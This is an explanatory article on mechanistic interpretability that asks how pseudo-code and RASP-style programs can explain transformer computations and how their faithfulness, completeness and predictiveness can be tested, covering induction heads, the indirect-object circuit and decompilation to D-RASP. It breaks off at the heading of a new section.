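# Pseudo-code as an explanation of neural networks, and how to test whether it is faithful

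## What it means to say that a network runs a program

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the numbers in that chain, often billions of them, but nobody writes down the resulting method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it from the trained network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this task to turning a compiled binary back into human-readable source code. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly one "as explicit as pseudocode".

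Researchers who explain how a network computes its output often state the explanation as a short program. A program description is any program or piece of pseudo-code offered as such an explanation. Writing one is easier than establishing that it is correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two groups analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and arrived at contradictory mechanisms. Both had looked valid, but at least one must be wrong, and plausibility did not help to determine which.

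### The network as a graph

The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words (single characters in toy examples). An embedding step turns each token into a vector. Each token's position has a residual stream, a running total that starts as this vector and to which every later part of the network adds its output.

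Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several heads that move information between positions in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can read from (in a language model, the position itself and those before it), takes the weighted average of their contents and adds the result to the residual stream. If x is the table of residual-stream vectors, with one row per position, the weights are `A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)`, where softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is `A x W_OV`. `W_QK` determines which positions the head reads from, and `W_OV` determines what information it moves. An MLP layer applies the same non-linear function to each position separately.

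After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vectors into logits, one score for each possible next token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A part's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input.

We can draw a network as a graph, with a node for each part and an edge wherever one part's output feeds another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence.

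Researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else, which they call ablation, and checking whether the behaviour remains. There is no neutral way to do this, because later parts of the network still process whatever is in the residual stream, so the missing activations have to be replaced with something.

- **Zero ablation** puts zeros there. Zero is an arbitrary value for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and later parts may depend on the activation's usual average as a kind of built-in constant.
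- **Mean ablation** puts in the average activation over some set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
- **Resampling ablation** puts in the activation that the same part produces on another input, so that later parts receive a value the network really does produce.

The result of such a test can depend heavily on what replaces the removed parts of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a test that kept only the circuit and replaced everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33 per cent of cases under zero ablation and in 3 per cent under resampling. The higher figure had little to do with the circuit. Other parts of a network often suppress a prediction, and zeroing them removes that suppression too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices, including whether to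 replace whole nodes or single edges, and at which token positions. A percentage "recovered" means little unless these choices are stated with it.

### RASP and the running fraction

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a small programming language designed around the transformer architecture. A RASP program works only with sequences as long as the input and with square true/false tables of the same width. It starts from `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

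An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, so `indices + 1` on a three-token input gives 1, 2, 3. Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a table with one row per query and one column per key. An entry is true if its key and query satisfy the condition. If the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3 and the condition is that the key is less than the query, the top row is true in one column, the middle row in two and the bottom row in all three. Aggregate takes such a table and a sequence of numbers, one per column, and for each row averages the numbers in the columns marked true. With the table above and the numbers 10, 20, 30, it returns 10, 15, 20. A row with no true entries gives 0.

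RASP was designed to match the transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler from RASP to transformer weights. In its account, a RASP sequence corresponds roughly to the content of the residual stream, an element-wise operation to an MLP layer, a selector to an attention pattern, and select plus aggregate to an attention head.

Here is a program that computes, at every position of a string, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

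```
is_x       = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The top line is element-wise. The middle line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The bottom line averages `is_x` over the selection. On the string "x a x x" it runs as follows:

| position | token | `is_x` | values that `prevs` selects | `frac_prevs` |
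|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3/4 |

One MLP layer followed by one attention head is enough to carry this out.

### The induction head

The best-known pseudo-code for a language model is less formal. Elhage and colleagues found, in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Spelled out:

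```
A = the current token
find an earlier position that holds A
B = the token that followed it there
output B
```

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the rule outputs "sat". Two heads in different layers do the work. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position just after it, so the position holding B also carries a record that A came before. The head in the later layer, the induction head proper, attends to positions whose recorded predecessor equals the current token, and copies the token there. In RASP, leaving out the condition that keeps each position from reading later ones, this takes three lines:

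```
prev_token = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match      = select(prev_token, tokens, ==)
output     = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

Translating the pseudo-code into RASP requires deciding cases that the pseudo-code leaves open. For example, if A has occurred twice, followed once by B and once by C, the pseudo-code does not specify which of them to output. The RASP version averages the two, while a trained head divides its attention between them in whatever proportion its weights produce.

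Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a memorised table of common word pairs would be useless. They find that heads fit the rule to varying degrees, with a clear subset showing the pattern far more than expected by chance. They also suggest that large models have a looser version of the rule, in which the earlier token need only resemble A. They support this with examples and correlations, but do not derive it from the weights. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later tested the rule quantitatively in a small model using causal scrubbing, a method based on resampling.

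### What a program adds to a circuit, and what it leaves open

A circuit diagram of the induction mechanism would show two nodes joined by an arrow, but not what information passes between them. The program includes that information as the variable `prev_token`, which gives a tester something to look for. If the program is right, some activations in the network carry the identity of the previous token, and changing them should change the output in a way the tester can predict.

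A program also fixes the order of the steps and the conditions under which they apply. RASP permits if-then-else but has no loop whose number of rounds depends on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers as many times as an input requires. One program also covers every input length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) includes select and aggregate as short Python functions that accept a sequence of any length, and the running-fraction program works unchanged on four tokens or four hundred. The network may not do the same thing at both lengths, but whoever wrote the program is committed to a prediction for each.

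However, the network only approximates the program's exact values. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and a head that "selects the earlier positions" will not weight them quite equally. The activation standing for 2/3 might decode to 0.65. The three lines don't specify how large such an error can get before the description counts as wrong. They also don't account for noise, meaning variation in the activations that none of the program's variables track. Finally, the program leaves out the rest of the network, which may be inactive on this task or may perform much of it.

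A program description of a network can be judged by three criteria. It is *faithful* if its steps, and not only its outputs, correspond to the network's. It is *complete* if it includes everything in the network that affects the behaviour under study. It is *predictive* if it correctly predicts the network's output on inputs that were not used to write it.

A program can have some of these properties without the others. If a network computes the running fraction with one MLP layer and one head, as above, but another head adds a small correction whenever the string begins with "a", the program is faithful to the part it describes but incomplete. If a network instead averages over only the last ten positions, the program matches it perfectly for up to ten tokens and fails to predict it at the eleventh, which an author who had looked only at short strings would not have seen. A program can also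 predict without error and still be unfaithful.

### Same outputs, same steps

Quicksort and mergesort both sort a list. Quicksort picks an element, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side in the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Given the same list, they return the same result but produce different intermediate lists. Two procedures are *extensionally equivalent* if they give the same output on every input in a stated domain, and *intensionally equivalent* if they also reach that output by the same steps. Quicksort and mergesort are only extensionally equivalent. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, uses this pair to distinguish programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs can implement the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

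A program could also compute the running fraction by counting the x's so far and dividing by the number of tokens so far, instead of averaging `is_x`. On "x a x x" the counts are 1, 1, 2, 3, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, and the answers are the same as before. The two programs give the same output on every string, but only the second has a variable that holds the count, so an experimenter with access to the activations might be able to find out which program the network resembles.

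Even the extensional question, whether the network and the program compute the same function, requires a specified set of inputs. Over a two-letter alphabet there are 2,046 strings of one to ten tokens, and a computer can check them all quickly. For arbitrary programs, Yanofsky points out, no general procedure can decide whether two of them compute the same function. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so checking them all would settle the question in principle, but a language model has far too many to check in practice.

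The intensional question is harder to answer because it is unclear when two steps count as the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm", and that pseudo-code is especially unsuitable for defining one because it has no exact semantics. Their example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version replaces a number with its remainder after division by the other, while another version subtracts repeatedly. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions no longer differ.

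Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, draws a different conclusion from the same two versions. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but a program that finds remainders another way implements only the remainder version. The relation runs one way, from the more detailed version to the less detailed one. This suits interpretability, where the sensible claim is that a network implements a three-line program at a stated level of detail, not that the two are the same object.

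Whether a network counts as running a program can depend on the level of detail at which the program is described, which is why stating the level matters. Lindner and colleagues compiled a sorting program into a transformer, then trained a projection that compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed from the original's. It appeared to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for every possible position. Lindner and colleagues concluded that compressed models may not stay faithful to the original program. But if the program is described only as working out each token's target position and then moving the token there, one could say that the compressed model still runs it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*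 (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without requiring anyone to find the interpretation first.

### Criteria for the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues had to settle what counts as a good account for a real language model. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people and then have one of them give something to the other, along the lines of "Mary and John reached the shop, and John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and their pseudo-code for finding it is short:

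1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

The circuit they matched to this has 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the correct name minus the score of the other one. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over many generated sentences. To compute F(C), they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. F(M) is 3.56.

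Wang and colleagues call a circuit C *faithful* to a network M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance. They found a difference of 0.46, and the circuit reached 87 per cent of the network's performance.

*Completeness* is needed because a circuit can pass that test with half the mechanism missing. If a network has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them gets the same score. Completeness therefore requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, the difference in score after the same nodes are removed from the circuit and the network, to be small for every set K of nodes in the circuit. In the two-copy example, removing the known copy from both breaks the circuit but not the network. Something similar happened in GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent,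 because backup heads took over the copying.

*Minimality* requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. Faithfulness and completeness don't ensure this, because the whole network trivially satisfies both. For each node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other nodes such that removing v as well as K, rather than K alone, changes F substantially, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every node in the circuit passed with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold for some of them.

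In the completeness test, discrepancies were small when K, the set of heads to remove, was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads. A greedy search for the worst K found a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and certain heads that lower the correct name's score. It came within 0.1 of the full network on the faithfulness measure, closer than the circuit Wang and colleagues preferred, and only the completeness test showed that it was the poorer account.

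Faithfulness here concerns only the average of one output score, so errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel. This makes it weaker than extensional equivalence. It also compares the network with part of itself. The three-step program is never run, and separate evidence about individual heads links it to the circuit. Some of that evidence is good. For more than 95 per cent of the names tested, a name mover that attends fully to a name puts it among its top five outputs, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. But the name movers' average attention to the correct name is 0.59, which is far from a clean "output the name that is left". The program also leaves out the heads that work against the right answer and the MLP layers, even though the network can't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

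None of the three criteria tests whether the program predicts the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this with sentences in which both names occur twice. For these sentences, step 2 of the pseudo-code removes both names, so step 3 has nothing to output. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent of the ordinary sentences. Adding extra mentions of only the subject produced no such rise. Wang and colleagues had therefore used the pseudo-code to locate a real weakness, though they concede that someone could have found it without the circuit. The pseudo-code does not explain why the network still favours the right name in the other 77 per cent.

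### Agreement step by step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness, citing Wang and colleagues as an example, and define a stricter standard. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to a model, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's activations there. Two explanations that agree on every output can differ completely in explanatory faithfulness. A program description is faithful to the degree that it is explanatorily faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be "runnable", meaning pseudo-code that one could imagine turning into working code, and to have stages that one can locate in the network.

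"Closely match" is hard to define because the program's value at some step is a symbol or a number, such as 2/3, while the network's value is a long vector. Somebody has to supply a translation between them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) makes this translation an explicit part of the claim. It defines an interpretation as a human-readable program, cut into as many steps as the network, together with functions that turn activations into the program's symbols and functions that turn the symbols back into activations. It then requires agreement on all but a small share ε of inputs, both in the intermediate values and in the final output when program steps replace network steps.

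They impose each requirement on every step separately, with the network's own activations as its input, and again on the program run from the beginning up to that step. The second check is needed because small errors can add up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the single-step checks guarantee only that the whole chain is right on at least half of them, and with twenty such steps they don't guarantee that it is right on any.

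## Translating a trained transformer into a program

Researchers arrived at the induction rule and the three-step rule for indirect objects by studying a few heads, guessing what they did, and then looking for evidence. An automatic translation would start from the weights instead, so that each line of the program could be traced to part of the network. The first attempts used networks that were easier to translate in this way.

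### Two earlier routes

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python. It relies on the network being close to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly and simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. This reduces the network to a few lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them.

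For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which is enough for two bits. With the variables renamed, the program updates those bits as follows, where `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

```
next_digit = carry ^ c ^ d
next_carry = (carry + c + d) > 1
```

The program performs column addition with a carry. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool called Dafny to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network's hidden states could still drift out of their clusters on long inputs.

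MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, although the networks had learned all 62 perfectly. Some of the other networks kept information in continuous values, so there were no clusters to find. In others the states were almost discrete, but noise had put a few wrong numbers into the lookup table. Michaud and colleagues remark that a person could see the formula in such a table. The automatic search missed it because it needed an exact fit, so a translation method can fail even when a simple program exists.

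Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrained a transformer during training so that it could be converted into code afterwards. Each variable has its own slot in the residual stream. A standard head reads one variable as its query and one as its key, uses a fixed rule to match each query value to a key value, and copies a third variable from a single position. Gradient descent cannot train all-or-nothing choices directly, so during training each choice is a weighted mixture of the options that gradually shifts towards one option. After training, the procedure keeps the most likely option for each choice and writes the model as a Python program.

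The printed program is faithful by construction because it carries out the same steps as the final model, but it may still give wrong answers or be hard to understand. On five of seven small tasks, the best programs got more than 99 per cent of output tokens right, but on ranking tokens by frequency, the best got only 76 per cent right. A program for sorting up to eight tokens was about 300 lines long and used many rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones.

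In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained such models and scored whole answers as well as single tokens. Their best baseline for frequency ranking got 83 per cent of tokens right but only 16 per cent of complete answers. The ranking programs they examined had over 2,000 lines, and they could trace individual mistakes through the code but did not recover the overall algorithm. They also found that the final sharpening can change the model drastically. In one addition run, the model with mixtures solved 90.5 per cent of test cases, while the Python extracted from the same checkpoint solved 14 per cent. The code is faithful to the sharpened model, but that model may be very different from the one that learned the task.

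### Rewriting the network exactly

Neither route applies to a transformer already trained in the ordinary way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts with small models of this kind, built like GPT-2. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program without changing what it computes, then shortens the program as far as its behaviour allows.

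The target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. It keeps RASP's select, aggregate and element-wise operations but replaces the true/false tables with real numbers, as in a transformer. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zero except for a 1 at the item that stands there, and `pos` does the same for the position number. There are four operations:

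- `select` takes a query variable, a key variable and a matrix, and gives a score to every pair of positions.
- `aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores, applies softmax, and takes the weighted average of some variable.
- `element_wise_op` works as in RASP.
- `project` turns a variable into a contribution to the logits.

The matrices and functions can be anything, including ones taken directly from a trained network, which is why an exact translation is possible.

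The first layer shows how it works. The residual stream at position i starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, x_i = E t_i + P p_i, where t_i and p_i are the entries of `token` and `pos`. A head scores position j from position i by computing x_iᵀ W x_j, where W is the head's `W_QK` matrix. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

```
score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (Eᵀ W E) t_j      token with token
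            + t_iᵀ (Eᵀ W P) p_j      token with position
            + p_iᵀ (Pᵀ W E) t_j      position with token
            + p_iᵀ (Pᵀ W P) p_j      position with position
```

These are the head's four selectors. Multiplying out the brackets eliminates the embedding dimensions, which usually mean nothing to a human reader. The matrix EᵀWE has a row and a column for every vocabulary item, and each entry shows how strongly one token attends to another. A head that always attends to the previous position would have large entries just beside the diagonal of PᵀWP.

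The head's weighted average also splits into two new variables, one for the average of `token` and one for the average of `pos`. Fixed matrices turn the pair back into the head's original output. The MLP becomes an element-wise operation on everything computed so far. After a first layer with H heads, the program therefore has 2 + 2H + 1 variables: the two initial ones, two for each head, and one for the MLP.

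The second layer repeats the construction with all of these as its starting variables. The finished program has a separate variable for every path information can take through the heads, such as "token, through head 3 of layer 1, then through head 1 of layer 2". Huang and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the program gives the same output as the network, and that a linear formula recovers the residual stream at every layer from the program's variables. This result is stronger than extensional equivalence because it covers intermediate values as well as outputs.

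The theorem depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, which GPT-2-style models apply to the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result. Because the standard deviation depends on all the contributions to the vector together, dividing by it prevents the sum from splitting into one term per path. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by trained constants and check whether the model still behaves as before. The theorem therefore gives an exact translation of a slightly altered copy of a real network, and the effect of the alteration has to be tested.

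The exact program is also enormous. In a model with four heads per layer, each existing variable gives rise to one new variable per head, which multiplies the total by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions of its inputs, which doubles the total. The number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. Every head needs a selector for every pair of variables, so the four heads of the last layer need 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, selectors. A one-layer model with four heads translates into 56 lines, and a four-layer model into 16,201,616.

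### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection between parts. The gate's value is the probability that the connection stays. Where a gate closes, a constant vector replaces whatever the connection carried. The constant is the same for every input and position, so no information gets through. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimise

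```
KL(original output, pruned output) + λ × (expected number of connections)
```

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger λ gives a shorter and usually less accurate program.

The method prunes from coarse to fine, so nobody has to write out 16 million lines first. It starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs, and removing a connection also removes every path that would have run through it. It then unfolds the remaining connections into separate paths, prunes those, and finally prunes individual selectors.

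Circuit researchers usually replace a removed component with zeros, averages or resampled activations. The trained constants are instead the values that best preserve the output, so they give the pruned program its best chance of matching the transformer. If later components depend only on a fixed input from the removed component, the constant supplies that input and the program no longer includes the component.

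The remaining program still contains learned matrices and functions. Huang and colleagues try to replace these with simple ones from a library, which they call primitives. The matrix primitives include "key equals query", "key is one before query" and "key is the start marker". The function primitives include one that leaves its input unchanged and one that keeps only the largest entry. They accept a matrix primitive if the program keeps at least 95 per cent of its earlier agreement with the network. If no primitive fits a matrix, they train it further to push its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

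Most operations in the published programs fit no primitive. Primitives replaced 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the projections and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. A reader has to interpret the rest from heat maps of the matrices or from sample inputs and outputs.

### An extracted program for copying a list

One network, with two layers and one head in each, learned to repeat a list in which no item occurs twice. Its input is a start marker, the list and a separator, after which it has to output the list again and then an end marker. Leaving out the special rules for the markers, the extracted program is:

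```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out))
logits2 = project(op=(out == end marker))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first four lines implement the induction rule, with one head for each step. On the list 7 2 5, `a1` holds the start marker at the 7, 7 at the 2, 2 at the 5, and 5 at the separator. `a2` holds the token that the rule retrieves, and `logits1` passes that token to the output. `logits2` adds a constant bias towards the end marker, so the program outputs the end marker when there is nothing else to output.

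| current token | where the program looks | what it finds | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the position after the start marker | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | the position after the first 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | the position after the first 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | the position after the first 5 | separator | end marker |

The top row relies on one of the omitted special rules, since the separator itself has no earlier copy to match.

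The pipeline derived the rule from the weights without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. The task removes the ambiguity in the original pseudo-code because an item that occurs only once in the list has only one successor.

Every matrix in this program is a library primitive. The network's own matrices show the same diagonal patterns, but less cleanly. The primitives' entries are multiplied by 10,000, so that softmax puts nearly all the weight on the matching position. Replacing the network's matrices with primitives raised the share of lists copied correctly from 93 to 100 per cent. The finished program copies better than the pruned model it came from, so it does not reproduce all of that model's errors.

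The program for nested brackets is shorter but less transparent. The network reads strings of opening brackets, "a", and closing brackets, "b", nested at most four deep, and at each step it has to say which symbols may come next:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp == out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

With no selector, the first line averages over all symbols so far and gives the fractions of "a", "b" and start markers. Sigmoid then scores each symbol separately, since several may be allowed at once. The second line determines which symbols are allowed, using a learned function with no matching primitive. Huang and colleagues fed this function sample inputs and inferred a rule from the results. "a" may follow if the fraction of "a" minus the fraction of "b" is less than four times the fraction of start markers. "b" may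 follow if there are more "a"s than "b"s, and the string may end if the two are equal. After "a a b", the fractions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so either "a" or "b" may come next, but the string may not end.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so the network can use its fraction to convert fractions back into counts. The rule in words is a human interpretation of a black-box function. The four lines agree with the network on 99 per cent of inputs, but that figure comes from running the learned function, not the rule in words.

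### Which networks the method could translate

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They were examining an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have a short RASP program. If the conjecture holds because the networks that generalise run short programs, the method should succeed on those networks and fail on the others.

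For each task they kept the model that did best on long inputs, and for some tasks they kept others too. Of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and addition, eight had a model that generalised, and the method translated all eight. It failed on the other three. The remaining 17 tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, like the nested brackets. Fourteen of these had a model that generalised, and the method translated nine of them. It failed on the three languages without such a model.

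For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line and the 16,201,616-line programs both shrank to the same three lines, which compute the fraction of each letter, pass the fractions to the logits and take the largest. Ten more one-layer models, trained from different random starting points, all gave a single program, although their pruned graphs took seven different forms. Because a program does not record which head performs each operation, it can show that two networks work alike even when their circuits look different.

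The three algorithmic failures are weaker evidence than they appear. On parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, the best network was right on only 94 per cent of inputs at the lengths it had trained on. On addition, it was right on 50 per cent. Networks that have not mastered a task are a poor test of whether those that master one without generalising tend to lack a short program.

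### What 90 per cent agreement allows

Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90 per cent. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program's predictions match the original network's on every token of the scored output. This is a strict threshold for long outputs. If an answer has 50 tokens and errors fall independently, 90 per cent agreement on whole answers corresponds to about 99.8 per cent agreement on single tokens. For finding the most frequent letter, where the answer is one token, the threshold requires only 90 per cent agreement on single tokens.

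The threshold does not restrict which inputs the program and the network can disagree on. For most tasks, input lengths were spread evenly up to 150 tokens. A program that agreed with the network up to length 135 and disagreed on everything longer would still score about 90 per cent, even though it would be wrong about the behaviour the study set out to explain.

Random samples can also miss rare inputs. Lee and colleagues had a program that labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. It was correct on every sampled test, but given seven copies of the value 4, it outputs "six". Its code does count seven, but "seven" was not among its possible outputs because no training example had required it. When they ran a sister model on all 335,922 possible inputs, it failed on 42, or about one in 8,000. Lee and colleagues were comparing a program with the right answers, but a sampled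 comparison between a program and a network can miss rare disagreements in the same way.

Some of the published programs fall below the threshold because Huang and colleagues apply it after pruning, and replacing operations with primitives can then lower accuracy. The accuracy of one program, which counts from one number up to another, fell from 94 to 86 per cent. That of another, which finds the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings, fell from 92 to 80 per cent. For each task, they also give a program from a different model that stays above 90 per cent.

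High agreement can also be uninformative, because a network and a program that each solve a task on 99 per cent of inputs must agree on at least 98 per cent, whatever steps they use. The copying program's reported agreement of 94 per cent is below this minimum, even though the network and the program each copy at least 99 per cent of lists correctly, presumably because the measurements differ in some detail. Match accuracy tests whether a program is predictive over the sampled inputs, but gives little evidence that it is faithful.

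The better evidence for faithfulness is that each surviving `select` or `aggregate` belongs to an identifiable head, and its matrix started out as a product of that head's weights. The method can therefore distinguish networks that a comparison of outputs could not. One model learned to copy lists in which items can repeat but no pair of adjacent items does. It solved the task almost perfectly at both an earlier checkpoint and the final one, but the two programs differed. The earlier program matched the current token and the previous one with two separate selectors and added the scores. By the end of training, an MLP was combining three consecutive tokens into one joint variable, and the program matched on that variable.

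However, the program becomes less closely tied to the network's weights as it gets shorter. Huang and colleagues train new constants, fit new functions in place of the split MLPs, and retrain the matrices that match no primitive. They train those matrices on the task itself and use agreement with the network only to decide when to stop. The theorem covers none of these changes, so experimenters have to test separately whether the final variables still correspond to the network's activations.

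### When no program comes out

Huang and colleagues interpret their failures as a finding about the networks. They argue that a model that does not generalise probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. They call this "an interesting scientific insight" and not a failure of the method. But the network may run a short program that the method missed, as MIPS did with its noisy lookup tables. No result could count against the method if every success showed that a short program exists and every failure showed that none does.

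Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a program, for instance when layer normalisation cannot be made linear or an MLP cannot be split, but they think this is uncommon. In the first of two checks, they pruned the failed models with the original layer normalisation left in place, which removes one possible cause of failure. Most of these models still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 per cent agreement. This supports their view, although a network could also need many connections because it spreads a simple computation over many parts.

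Second, they took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100, and required agreement only up to length 50. Three of the six could now be pruned to a sparse form. These three had failed originally because the program had to cover longer inputs too. A compact description of them exists within the training range, but it can't be used to explain why they break down on longer inputs. The other three did the task almost perfectly up to length 50 and still could not be translated, which is the best evidence for the authors' view.

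The five formal languages on which a network generalised but the method failed are harder to reconcile with that view. In one of them, strings must end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. Earlier theoretical work shows that C-RASP, a dialect closely related to D-RASP, cannot express this language, so the failure is expected. Another consists of brackets nested at most three deep. The method translated the networks for depths two, four and twelve, but at depth three it could not make layer normalisation linear, although that network was right on every test input up to length 150. A short program for depth three exists, because changing "four times" to "three times" in the depth-four rule gives one. The network may compute the answer differently, but nothing about the task suggests that it must.

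Repeated training runs also show that generalising and being translatable don't always go together. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. On copying lists with unique neighbouring pairs, all ten generalised, but the method translated only seven. On the interleaved majority task, none generalised by their criterion, but the method translated two. The overall trend still favours the conjecture. For a single network, though, a failed translation is consistent with both explanations. Measuring how often the method misses an existing program would require networks whose programs are known in advance.

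## Running a program in place of part of the network

Huang and colleagues could compare a whole program with a whole network because their networks were small. Nobody has such a program for an ordinary language model, but researchers can still test a program that describes one part of it. They remove that part, pass the program's output to the rest of the network in its place, and measure how much worse the network performs on ordinary text. This test runs the program itself, whereas Wang and colleagues, in their study of indirect objects, ran only the network's own heads.

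The usual measure of damage is perplexity. A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

Rebuilding a component from its description is an older idea. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the weights of the image classifier InceptionV1 to work out how some of its neurons detect curves. They then built artificial curve neurons by hand on the same principles. The artificial neurons responded much like the originals to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations. Replacing part of a network with a program is a harder test than comparing responses side by side, because the program's errors carry into later layers.

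### A program for every attention head

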